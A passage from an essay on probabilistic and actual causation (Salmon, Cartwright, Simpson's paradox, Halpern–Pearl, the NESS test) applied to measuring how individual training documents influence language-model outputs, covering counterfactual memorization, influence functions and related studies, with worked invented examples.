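In the bottom row the barometer easily meets the partition requirement, with 66% against 6%. But within either of the rows above it, the reading makes no difference. Salmon, who took the term from Hans Reichenbach, says that the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In general, D screens off C from B in class A when

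$$P(B\mid A, C, D)=P(B\mid A, D)\neq P(B\mid A, C)$$

The barometer, however, doesn't screen off the pressure. On days when the barometer drops, storms occur 80% of the time if the pressure has really fallen and 5% of the time if it hasn't. Reichenbach hoped to define causation in terms of relations like these. Salmon leaves open whether that can be done, but he observes that screening off rules out many false causes without requiring a separate notion of causation.

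### Differences that don't come from a cause

Cartwright examines the requirement as a test of generic claims, such as "Aspirins relieve headaches". She grants that a difference in frequency can be sufficient for a generic claim, but only in the right reference class, which is hard to find. She also disagrees with Grünbaum about single cases.

A common remedy for the barometer problem is to count only within classes where all the common causes are the same. Cartwright points out that this isn't enough, because how cases got into the class can also produce a difference. Suppose 400 children apply to a school, and talent for sport and talent for mathematics are unrelated among them: 100 have both talents, 100 have only talent for sport, 100 have only talent for mathematics, and 100 have neither. The school admits everyone with at least one talent. Among its 300 pupils, half of the 200 who are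 good at sport are also good at mathematics, compared with all 100 who are bad at sport. Talent for sport appears to halve the rate of mathematical talent, although neither affects the other.

Causes that work by chance are another difficulty. A machine might have a button that, when pressed, has a 50% chance of both ringing a bell and flashing a light, and otherwise does nothing. Even when we count only the button presses, the bell rings if and only if the light flashes. If nothing inside the machine determines the outcome in advance, there is no earlier common cause left to hold fixed. Cartwright also mentions quantum mechanics, where measurements on distant particles are correlated although, on the standard account, the correlation has no causal explanation.

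A difference in frequency doesn't show which is the cause and which is the effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if smokers are more likely than others to have lung cancer, then people with lung cancer are also more likely than others to be smokers. The second fact follows from the first by arithmetic, so the investigator needs other evidence, such as the order of events, to identify the cause.

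Cartwright advises inferring causes by elimination. A cause can raise the probability of its effect, but so can many other things, and we may infer the cause once we have ruled those out. This seems right, and it means that frequencies are only part of the evidence.

### Causes that make no difference

Cartwright's more damaging claim is that the condition isn't necessary. A real cause can fail it.

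Cartwright starts from an example in Salmon's 1971 paper. He imagined a game with two biased pennies, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and gave a mixture of quickly and slowly decaying atoms as a parallel from physics. In Cartwright's version, a fair coin decides whether a strong or a weak radioactive source goes into an empty box. Within a set time, the strong source emits a particle with a probability of 0.9 and the weak one with a probability of 0.1, so the overall probability of a particle is 0.5. If the weak source is in the box and a particle appears, the weak source certainly produced it, even though putting that source in the box lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

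This example refutes the view that a cause must *raise* the probability of its effect, but not Grünbaum's view, which requires only that the two frequencies differ, as 0.1 and 0.9 do. Cartwright's variant refutes his view too. Suppose that both sources have the same probability of emitting a particle, say 0.6. Then the probability that a particle appears is 0.6 whichever source is in the box. The source that is present still produces any particle that appears, but swapping it for the other doesn't change how often particles appear.

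The variant belongs to a larger family of cases that statisticians know as Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every part of a population disappears or reverses in the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about smoking. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer, that city pollution is an even stronger cause, and that most smokers live in the country. Here are some invented numbers, which I have balanced exactly:

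| | Lung cancer among smokers | Lung cancer among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 24 of 800 (3%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| City | 26 of 200 (13%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Smoking more than doubles the cancer rate in both places, yet the bottom row shows no difference between smokers and non-smokers. If the rate among city smokers were 9% instead of 13%, smokers as a whole would have a lower cancer rate than non-smokers (4.2% against 5%), and smoking would seem to protect against cancer.

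A single cause can also have opposite effects that cancel. Cartwright describes a decongestant whose patented ingredient is a powerful sedative. The manufacturer always packages this ingredient with an equally powerful stimulant, so people who take the decongestant are no sleepier than people who don't. Someone who compared the two groups would conclude that the ingredient doesn't affect sleepiness.

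The decongestant has a second ingredient that cancels the effect of the first, but in Germund Hesslow's well-known example, which Cartwright also uses, a single drug has both effects. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vessel, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and that thrombosis affects 30 in 10,000 of the women who become pregnant and 10 in 10,000 of the others. The rate among women who don't take the pill is then 20 in 10,000. Suppose also that the pill always prevents pregnancy, and that 20 in 10,000 of the women who take it have a thrombosis. The rates are equal, so the pill fails the requirement, although it doubles the risk for women who would not have become pregnant without it. Knowing this would be useful, because a chemist might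 be able to remove the harmful effect and keep the contraceptive one.

### Holding other causes fixed

The usual repair is to compare cases that are alike in the other factors that affect the outcome. According to Twardy and Korb (2004), many philosophers have accepted that C causes E only if C raises the probability of E in every class formed by dividing the population by all the other factors causally relevant to E. In the smoking table, this means reading the country and city rows separately and ignoring the total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cartwright herself proposed a version of this condition in 1979, and Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker one, in which a cause has to raise the probability in at least one class and lower it in none. An even weaker condition would be enough for Grünbaum's purposes, that the factor changes the frequency in at least one class.

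However, holding everything fixed would hide some real causes. If smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, then among people with the same amount of tar, smokers and non-smokers will have the same rate of cancer, and smoking will appear harmless. The rule is therefore to hold fixed the other causes of the effect, except those that the supposed cause brings about. This makes the repair circular as a definition of causation, because choosing the classes requires already knowing a good deal about what causes what. The encyclopedia suggests that the circularity may be less of a problem than it looks, since some patterns of probability fit only one set of causal relations. A simpler, practical problem for investigators is that they won't have held fixed any cause that nobody has thought of.

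The repair also doesn't resolve the case of the contraceptive pill. The pill affects pregnancy, so the rule doesn't hold pregnancy fixed, and the rates of thrombosis with and without the pill stay equal. To find the harmful effect, one has to break the rule and compare only women who don't become pregnant, among whom 20 in 10,000 develop thrombosis with the pill and 10 in 10,000 without it. The encyclopedia calls this a component effect, as opposed to the net effect, by analogy with the separate forces that act on a body. The answer to "Does the pill cause thrombosis?" depends on which effect is meant.

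In the example with two radioactive sources, the box always contains exactly one, so nobody can vary one source while keeping the other absent. An experimenter would have to add some empty boxes and some with both sources. Adding a source would then raise the probability of at least one particle from 0 to 0.6 in an empty box, and from 0.6 to 0.84 in a box that already held the other source, so both sources would pass the test. Similarly, the sedative in the decongestant would pass if someone sold the stimulant on its own. The repair identifies the comparison that would reveal the cause, but the existing data may not include that comparison.

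Cartwright has come to doubt the repair. She says that Grünbaum may have intended it all along as a constraint on the reference class, but she quotes his remark that it is "utterly chimerical" to base research on finding two people who differ in only one respect. She also doubts that suitable classes always exist. Some drugs help many patients and make others worse, and often nobody can describe in advance who belongs to which group. There may be a description that nobody has found yet, or people may simply vary. Researchers who assume that a description exists may waste a lot of money looking for it.

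### Whether exact balance ever happens

Another way to save the requirement is to deny that causes ever cancel exactly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes, who developed methods for inferring causes from statistical data, make an assumption of this kind. The smoking example shows why it is attractive. I had to choose the rate among city smokers to make the totals agree, and almost any other rate would have made them differ. The combinations of numbers that make causes cancel exactly have measure zero, which roughly means that numbers picked at random from a continuous range would have no chance of doing so.

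Cartwright rejects the argument because people set such numbers deliberately. The makers of the decongestant adjusted the stimulant until it balanced the sedative, since they wanted a pill that made nobody sleepy. She quotes the economist Kevin Hoover, who makes the same point about economic policy. Governments try to set policy so that it offsets other influences, and the more they succeed, the more common exact balance becomes. This is a good reply for anything that people have designed or regulated, but it has less force against using the assumption in systems that nobody has adjusted. Methods that use the assumption have also done well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal modelling, which includes these methods, has largely replaced theories that define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect.

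Her other reply applies to both kinds of system. Probabilities can only be estimated from samples, so a near balance looks the same as an exact one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5.0% and 5.1% at the usual level of significance, a study would need about 750,000 people in each group. A smaller study would probably report no difference, and someone who treated the requirement as a strict test would then dismiss a real cause. In the smoking table, 50 of the 1,000 smokers had lung cancer, but only 20 would have had it at the rates for non-smokers in the same places. Smoking therefore accounts for 30 extra cases that cannot be seen from the totals.

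## The view that influence is a difference between training runs

The partition requirement is much easier to apply to models than to dreamers, because a developer can train a model without a particular document as many times as the budget allows, while Grünbaum's city dweller couldn't arrange a hundred days without seeing a house.

The reference class is a set of training runs with the same model size and training procedure. The supposed cause X is that a run's training data included the example z, and Y is the output to explain. The effect of z on Y is then

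$$P(Y\mid z\text{ in})-P(Y\mid z\text{ out})$$

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 small models, half of them with the history society's page about Dunmarrow, and asks each model once when the town was founded. The counts are invented:

| Training runs | Number of runs | Answers of "1847" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the page | 500 | 155 | 31% |
| Without the page | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The effect is 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23 to 31. The page meets the partition requirement. The 20 correct answers in the bottom row come from models that learned the date elsewhere or guessed it.

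A single pair of runs would be much less informative. In only about 30% of pairs (0.31 × 0.96), the model with the page would answer "1847" and the model without it would answer something else. In about 3%, only the model without the page would give the right date, so the page would seem harmful.

The 31% is also an average, which can hide differences between models. Every model that trained on the page might answer "1847" with a probability of 31%, or 31% of them might have learned the date and always give it, while the rest never do. The developer could find out by asking each model several times.

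### Why inclusion should be random

Comparing models that already exist would avoid training new ones, but the comparison is more likely to mislead. A developer who collects small local websites will tend to get both the history society's page and the genealogy forum. Suppose that the page has no effect, and that models answer "1847" 30% of the time if they trained on the forum and 4% of the time if they didn't. If 90% of the models with the page also have the forum, compared with 10% of the models without the page, then models with the page will answer "1847" 27.4% of the time, and models without it 6.6% of the time. The page, like the barometer, looks like a cause because it is correlated with the real one.

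Now suppose the developer tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to include the page. The coin has nothing to do with the forum, so the forum will be about equally common in both groups. If half of all runs have it, both groups answer "1847" 17% of the time, and the false difference disappears. The coin toss also tends to balance every other cause of the answer, including the unknown causes that made it impractical to hold all other causes fixed. The groups can still differ by chance, but the confidence interval allows for that.

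The coin toss also settles the direction of causation, since a model's answer can't affect a toss made before training. But a comparison among runs can still mislead if the developer throws away those that do badly on a history quiz, because the surviving runs are then like the pupils at Cartwright's selective school. The comparison can also show no difference for a page whose two opposite effects cancel out, as with the contraceptive pill.

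### Thousands of image classifiers

Machine learning researchers reached this definition through a puzzle about image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. These programs learn to reproduce the labels of their training images even when those labels are wrong or baffling, which they could only do by memorizing them. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory that memorization is useful because many real images are of rare kinds with only one or two examples in the training data.

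"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" defines memorization of a training image as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the whole dataset, minus the probability after training on the dataset without that image. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, but in the probability that the model labels the test image correctly.

Measuring this directly is impractical because each image needs its own set of runs without it, which comes to millions of runs for 50,000 images and a standard error below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained every model on a random 70% of the images. Each image was missing from about 30% of the runs, so the same runs could be used to measure the effect of every image. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 each on two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100.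 This method measures an image's effect on a model that lacks 30% of the data, which may differ from its effect on a model trained on all the other images.

The ImageNet experiment found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct label on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved about 2.9% of the test images, and most of those had only one such training image. When the increase exceeded 40 percentage points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same set of photos.

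With estimates this noisy, some pairs will be selected by chance. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with a separate batch of 2,000 runs, about 82% of the pairs in each list appeared in the other. As a better check, they removed all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the test images they were supposed to influence fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 2.5 points, almost all of it on those images. This is strong evidence that the method had found real causes, at least as a group.

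Feldman and Zhang also tried training most of the network once on all the data and retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 memorized images, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The removed images had already shaped the representation that the last layer used, so these runs didn't fully exclude them.

### Counterfactual memorization in language models

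Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. Their behaviour measure is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. Counterfactual memorization is the average of this measure over models that trained on the document, minus its average over models that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)]$$

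Here S is a random subset of the corpus, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is the share of correct tokens. The definition is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three corpora (news, web pages and Wikipedia articles). Each model had about 112 million weights and trained on a random quarter of some two million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and 300 didn't. A document's score was how much more accurately the models that had trained on it predicted its tokens than the models that hadn't. The highest scores went to unusual text such as tables, foreign languages and text in capital letters. One report in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models which had trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens. Ordinary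 news reports of particular events came next. Some very difficult text scored low because even the models that trained on it couldn't predict it.

Text with many copies in the corpus also scored low. Two nearly identical template-generated pages about stock options each scored about 0.036. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

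The reason lies in what the runs without the document still contain. Suppose a document has ten near-copies. Each run leaves out any given copy with a probability of 75%, so it leaves out all ten with a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The other 94% of the runs "without" the document trained on at least one near-copy, and they predict the text almost as well as the runs with it. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to learn the text. It means that this copy added little, which may be an unsatisfactory answer for the owner of one copy. (Whether each copy could still be a cause is a matter for the view that causes need only contribute.)

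Zhang and colleagues also measured the influence of training documents on news articles outside the training set. A typical article received almost no influence from any single document. The exceptions mostly had a near-twin in the training data:

| Training document and article | Influence |
|---|---|
| The same report at two versions of a web address | 0.378 |
| The same agency report on two websites | 0.121 |
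| Two slightly different write-ups of a hockey game | 0.067 |
| Two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed | 0.036 |

Below 0.02 they could see no relation between the documents. But their models were tiny by current standards, and they suspected that more capable models might show strong influence between documents that share a meaning without sharing words, so the result doesn't show that influence always requires shared wording.

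They repeated the measurement on articles that a larger model, Grover, had generated, and the strongest influences were about half as large. But they measured how well their own small models predicted Grover's articles when trained with and without each document, which is at best indirect evidence of what made Grover write them.

Rankings from separate sets of 96 models already agreed closely, so 400 models were more than enough for this purpose. Almost nobody could train a very large model even 96 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) aims to fit many pretraining experiments into a single run so that they share its compute. Other methods avoid retraining altogether.

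### The order of training as a natural experiment

Partway through a single pass over its corpus, a model has trained on some documents and not yet on others. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) realised in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that a single run can therefore provide both the trained and untrained cases for the comparison. They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose developers published the training data in the order it was used, along with versions of each model saved during training.

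Comparing a model before and after it trained on a batch isn't enough, because the model is also getting better at text in general. Lesci and colleagues therefore subtract its improvement on text that it never trained on:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{trained}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{held out}}$$

Suppose that the average log-probability of the passages in a batch rises from −5,000 to −4,900, and that of the held-out passages from −5,020 to −4,950. The improvements are 100 and 70, so the effect of training on the batch is 30. (The numbers are invented.)

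Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is hard to dispute, and that without that training the two sets of passages would have improved by the same amount on average. The second assumption is plausible because the developers shuffled the data, so the model reached the passages in random order. The two sets can differ in difficulty as long as they would have improved equally. This is useful when a developer has removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out text.

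Lesci and colleagues applied the method to about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. Training on a batch had a larger immediate effect early in the run than later, broadly following the size of the training steps. Yet by the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches was no longer detectable, and the most recent batches had the strongest remaining effect. Effects were larger and lasted longer in bigger models, while the smallest model showed no lasting effect. The fading is consistent with what Chang and colleagues saw with their invented facts.

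This design has the advantage of measuring the effect on a particular model. The subset studies average over many models, so, as Lesci and colleagues point out, they measure what a kind of model tends to memorize, and a particular model may be unusual. But this design gives only an average for passages that the model trained on at about the same time. It also measures how well the model predicts those passages, so it wouldn't reveal whether the page about Dunmarrow changed an answer to a user.

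Many researchers say that a model has memorized a passage if it can complete the passage word for word from the opening. Lesci and colleagues point out that this test also estimates the difference between training with and without the passage, but assumes that a model trained without it would have no chance of completing it. That assumption is reasonable for a long and complex passage, and the Munich court assumed roughly the same about song lyrics. For a short answer such as "1847", it would ignore the 4% of models that give the date without training on the page.

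### Adjusting for other causes

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) also avoid retraining, but without random assignment. They ask whether models that fill in blanks, as in "Barack Obama was born in ____", use the meaning of the sentence or just pick a word that often appears near "Barack Obama".

They first drew a diagram of what they believe causes what, from facts in the world to sentences in the corpus to the model's prediction. The diagram determines which other factors Z they must adjust for. They then estimate

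$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

where do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of merely observing it. This is the repair from the smoking example in the form of a calculation. In that table half the people lived in the country and half in the city, so if everybody smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 13%, or 8%. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6%, or 3.5%. The adjustment recovers an effect of 4.5 points that the totals had hidden.

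For one widely used model, BERT-base, Elazar and colleagues estimate three effects on a scale of 100:

- A word's being the one that appears most often with the subject raises the model's use of it by 18.5 points.
- A word's being the one that appears most often with the sentence pattern, such as "was born in", raises it by 12.4 points.
- The exact sentence's being in the training data raises it by about 3 points.

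The third effect is small, especially since a hypothetical model that always answered correctly would score 1.6. The first is more convincing because it was close to zero in untrained models and averaged 17.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6, across 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their seeds. It also varied with the kind of fact, from almost zero for people's occupations to 58 points for the manufacturers of products. A single average for "facts" therefore omits large differences, as one would expect from Eells's view that causal claims are relative to a population.

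The method's weakness is that it adjusts only for the factors in the diagram. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the diagram includes every factor that matters. For example, a model might guess that Enrico Fermi was born in Italy because his name sounds Italian. Since "Italy" also often appears near his name in the training data, the guess would look like an effect of that frequency. Choosing the training examples by coin toss would remove this worry, but it would require training the models.

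### Leaving out one example

The leave-one-out effect is the change in the behaviour measure when a developer retrains the model without one example and keeps everything else. If m is the behaviour measure and D the full corpus, it is

$$\text{LOO}(z)=\mathbb{E}[m(\theta_D)]-\mathbb{E}[m(\theta_{D\setminus z})]$$

The averages are over seeds. If m is the probability of answering "1847", this is the difference described at the start of this section, with the rest of the corpus held fixed. Finding it for every document would take at least one retraining per document, and many more to average over seeds.

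Influence functions use calculus instead of retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes the version for language models. The method calculates how the trained parameters would change if an example were given slightly more weight in training, rather than if it were removed.

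1. Training finds the weights θ* that minimise the average loss on the N examples, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ*) = 0.
2. Add a small extra weight ε to the loss on example z. The new minimum, θ*(ε), satisfies ∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε∇ℓ_z(θ*(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of J, called the Hessian, the result is

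$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_z(\theta^*)=0$$

4. Solve for the shift in the weights, and multiply by the gradient of m to find the change in the behaviour measure:

$$\frac{dm}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla m(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta^*)$$

The last factor, the training gradient, describes how example z pushes on each weight. The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move in response. In directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply, the other examples keep the weights from moving much. Where that loss is nearly flat, a small push moves them a long way. The first factor, the test gradient, describes how much the behaviour measure changes when the weights move. An example can therefore have a large training gradient and still have no influence on an output, if it moves only weights that don't affect that output.

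Each example in the full corpus has a weight of 1/N, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. The estimated leave-one-out effect is the influence divided by N.

A simple model has one weight and learns the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The loss on each number is half the squared distance from the weight, so the trained weight is 4 and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, which gives an influence of 6 on the weight. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the weight by 6/5, to 2.8, but the true average of the other four numbers is 2.5. The estimate is off because removing one number in five is a large change. With a million numbers, the error would be negligible.

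The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian has an inverse. These assumptions hold for the average of five numbers, but large language models generally don't satisfy them, which may affect the accuracy of attribution scores. The formula is attractive because it saves computation. Grosse and colleagues point out that one can compute the product of the first two factors once for a given output, then multiply it by the gradient of each training example. With further approximations, they did this for a model with 52 billion weights.

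Sign conventions for influence scores differ, so readers should check which one is in use. If m is the loss on the output, a negative influence means the example made the output more likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means removing the example should make the model less confident.

The formula resembles the first-order effect of one training step, but with the inverse Hessian in place of the step size. Li and colleagues computed both formulas accurately for a small classifier and found that they ranked the training examples in almost unrelated orders. They also found that ranking examples by the effect of removing each one can give a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one a sizeable extra weight, even without approximation.

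### Documents, groups and themes

So far z has been one document, but the definition doesn't require this. A developer could toss the coin for a single sentence, a website or every story about a rebellious robot, and the answer can depend heavily on this choice.

Suppose a million documents in a corpus contain stories about robots that turn on their makers. As in the earlier example, a model asked for a robot story uses that plot 30% of the time after training on them and 2% of the time after training without them. If the effect were spread evenly, each document would contribute 0.000028 percentage points. A developer who sampled one story per model would need about 42 trillion models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one document's effect, and about two dozen in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect of the whole theme.

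So finding no effect when documents are tested one at a time doesn't show that the theme has no influence. The effect of one document might be even smaller than an equal share of the group's effect. If 10,000 stories are enough to teach the model the plot, then removing one from a million changes practically nothing. The individual effects don't add up to the effect of the group, because each test leaves the other 999,999 stories in place.

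Large models may often be in this situation. Grosse and colleagues estimate that the influence on a typical output is spread over many training passages, although a few passages have much more than the rest. Tailor and colleagues warn that adding up individual scores ignores interactions between examples and counts near-duplicates repeatedly. The sums can still be useful for ranking groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the actual effects on several real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off, but they also showed theoretically that this needn't hold in general.

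Removing a large group also leaves the model with less data, which hardly matters when removing one document. Feldman and Zhang controlled for this by also removing random images. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points, so only about 0.8 points reflect which images they removed. Similarly, a developer who removes a million robot stories should compare the result with a model trained without a million random documents. Replacing the robot stories with stories about friendly robots would be a different experiment, probably with a larger effect.

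Someone also has to decide which documents belong to the theme. If a filter catches 90% of the stories about rebellious robots, 100,000 remain, and those might be enough to keep the plot's frequency at nearly 30%. The developer would then find almost no difference between the two groups of runs, even though the theme as a whole accounts for 28 points.

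## The view that a cause of one output need only contribute to it

Cartwright argues that a cause only has to contribute to its effect, against Grünbaum's assumption that a cause must make a difference in the single case. She uses the example of a trainee assassin who shoots and kills the President. An experienced assassin beside the trainee would have fired if the trainee hadn't, so the trainee's shot killed the President but didn't affect whether the President died. Making a difference is a common sign that something contributed, but some causes don't make one.

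The page about Dunmarrow may be in the same position as the trainee. If the model learned the date from the page but would otherwise have learned it from the genealogy forum, a model retrained without the page will give the same answer, so the page's leave-one-out effect is zero.

Cartwright also objects to the opposite mistake, which is to infer that a cause produced a particular outcome because it makes such outcomes more likely. If experiments have shown that pages like this one make the answer "1847" more common, this answer might still have come from the forum or from a lucky guess, just as a patient who recovers after an effective treatment may have recovered on her own. Even Grünbaum's footprint would be doubtful evidence of a foot if hoaxers had been making prints on the beach with a mould.

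### Preemption and overdetermination

In preemption, one cause brings about the effect, and a backup that would have been enough by itself does not. Halpern (2015) uses a well-known example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's reaches it.

An effect is overdetermined when several causes act together and each is sufficient to produce it. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) gives the example of two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Intuitively, each throw is a cause of the bottle shattering. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This "but-for" test clears each child, because the bottle would have shattered without that child's throw.

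Training can produce both preemption and overdetermination. Suppose the corpus contains two identical copies of the page, A and B, and no other source for the date. When the model trains on a copy, the push on its score for "1847" is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that year. If p is 2% when the model trains on A, the push is proportional to 0.98. Suppose this raises p to 99%, and p is still 99% when the model trains on B. The push from B is then proportional to 0.01, about a hundredth as strong. Copy A has preempted copy B, which would have taught the model the date if A hadn't. If both copies are in the same batch, their pushes are equal, and the date is overdetermined.

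(One exposure rarely has so large an effect. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the effect also faded between exposures, so a later copy would usually have some of the work to do again. Real cases are probably mixtures.)

One way to rescue the idea of difference-making is to look for a chain of events in which each makes a difference to the next. The President's death depended on the bullet in flight, since by then the expert had decided not to fire, and the bullet's flight depended on the trainee's shot. Cartwright doubts that every case of preemption contains such a chain, and the example of the two copies seems to support her. Until the model reaches B, B is available as a backup, so the final answer doesn't yet depend on what the model learned from A. After the model trains on B, the answer depends on the current weights, but the model would have known the date by then even without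 A. Cartwright also points out that this approach gives up the claim that a cause itself must make a difference to its effect.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined singular causation, which they call actual causation. They describe a situation with variables and equations, then ask the but-for question while holding some other facts fixed. In Halpern's modified version, X is an actual cause of Y if it meets three conditions.

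1. X and Y both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change X, Y doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

For the case of preemption, let A and B be 1 if the corpus contains that copy. Let T_A and T_B be 1 if that copy teaches the model the date, and let Y be 1 if the model answers "1847". The equations are

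$$T_A=A,\qquad T_B=B\wedge\neg T_A,\qquad Y=T_A\vee T_B$$

In the actual run, the corpus contains both copies and A teaches the model the date, so T_B is 0. If we hold T_B at 0 and remove A, neither copy teaches the model the date and the answer disappears, so A is a cause. Removing B changes nothing, whichever facts we hold fixed, because A still teaches the model the date. So B isn't a cause, which matches the usual verdict on Billy.

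When both copies act together, the only equation is Y = A ∨ B, and the versions of the definition disagree. The versions that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 and 2005 let us set other variables to values they didn't actually have. With B set to 0, Y depends on A, so A is a cause, and B is one for the same reason. Under the modified version, we must leave B at 1, and then removing A has no effect, so neither copy is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause", which Halpern thinks is often what people mean by a cause in ordinary speech.

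This verdict depends on which variables are in the causal model. Suppose we add three that record how the trained model learned the date: only from A, only from B, or from both. If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0 and remove A, the answer disappears, so A is now a cause in its own right, and so is B. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who adds such variables cares about the mechanism. But if we add only the variable for learning from B alone, A is a cause and B isn't even part of one. He considers that a feature too, since the argument is then about which causal model best describes the situation. But if two websites with identical pages were competing for a payment, each could propose the variable that favours it.

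A more practical solution is to measure the probability of the output instead of whether it occurs. The model might output "1847" with a probability of 60% after training on one copy and 75% after training on both. Each copy raises the probability by 15 points when the other is present, so an ordinary comparison would detect both contributions. Overdetermination is most troublesome when a yes-or-no measure hides such differences in probability, or when extra copies add nothing.

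### The NESS test

Legal theorists have a test for such cases, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré originated and Richard Wright worked out in detail. A condition is a cause if it is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set (NESS), that is, a set of actual conditions that is enough for the outcome but wouldn't be without that element. For the overdetermined date, one such set contains copy A, the training procedure and the user's question. Without A, the rest of the set isn't enough to produce "1847", so A is a cause. B is also a cause, because a similar set contains B in place of A. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity that the but-for test requires.

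Preemption is harder for this test. Halpern (2014) discusses an example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, so the test seems to make Claire's poison a cause. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which didn't happen. Halpern objects that the set is sufficient without that condition, because if Pamela wasn't alive then, she was already dead. He also asks where the list of conditions would end, since it might have to mention that Pamela had no immunity and nobody gave her an antidote.

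The same difficulty arises with training. One page is sufficient for an answer only given the random seed, the order of the batches and much of the other text. But we can't add "the rest of the corpus" to the set, because the rest includes copy B, which would make A unnecessary. We have to know what the model would have output after training on the other text without B, and we can learn that only from a counterfactual training run. The test therefore needs the same experiments as the counterfactual view, although it leads to a different conclusion.

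Beckers shows formally how close the two approaches can be. He examines seven definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who present their newest one as an alternative to counterfactual accounts. He proves that it is equivalent both to one of their earlier definitions, which uses sufficient conditions, and to a counterfactual definition. The wider dispute isn't close to ending. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions.

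The definitions agree about many simple cases. Halpern proves that any event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of his and Pearl's definition. So if removing a page would have changed the answer, the page was an actual cause of it. A page may also have been a cause even if removing it wouldn't have changed the answer.

### One page in ten copies

Measures of influence can differ widely in the simplest case of overdetermination. Suppose the corpus contains k copies of the page, and the model answers "1847" if and only if it trained on at least one of them.

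Removing one copy from the full corpus has no effect if k is 2 or more. Now suppose that a developer tosses a coin for each copy in each run. A run that includes copy A always gives the answer. A run without A fails to give it only if the other k − 1 copies are also missing, so the difference is

$$P(Y\mid A\text{ in})-P(Y\mid A\text{ out})=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}$$

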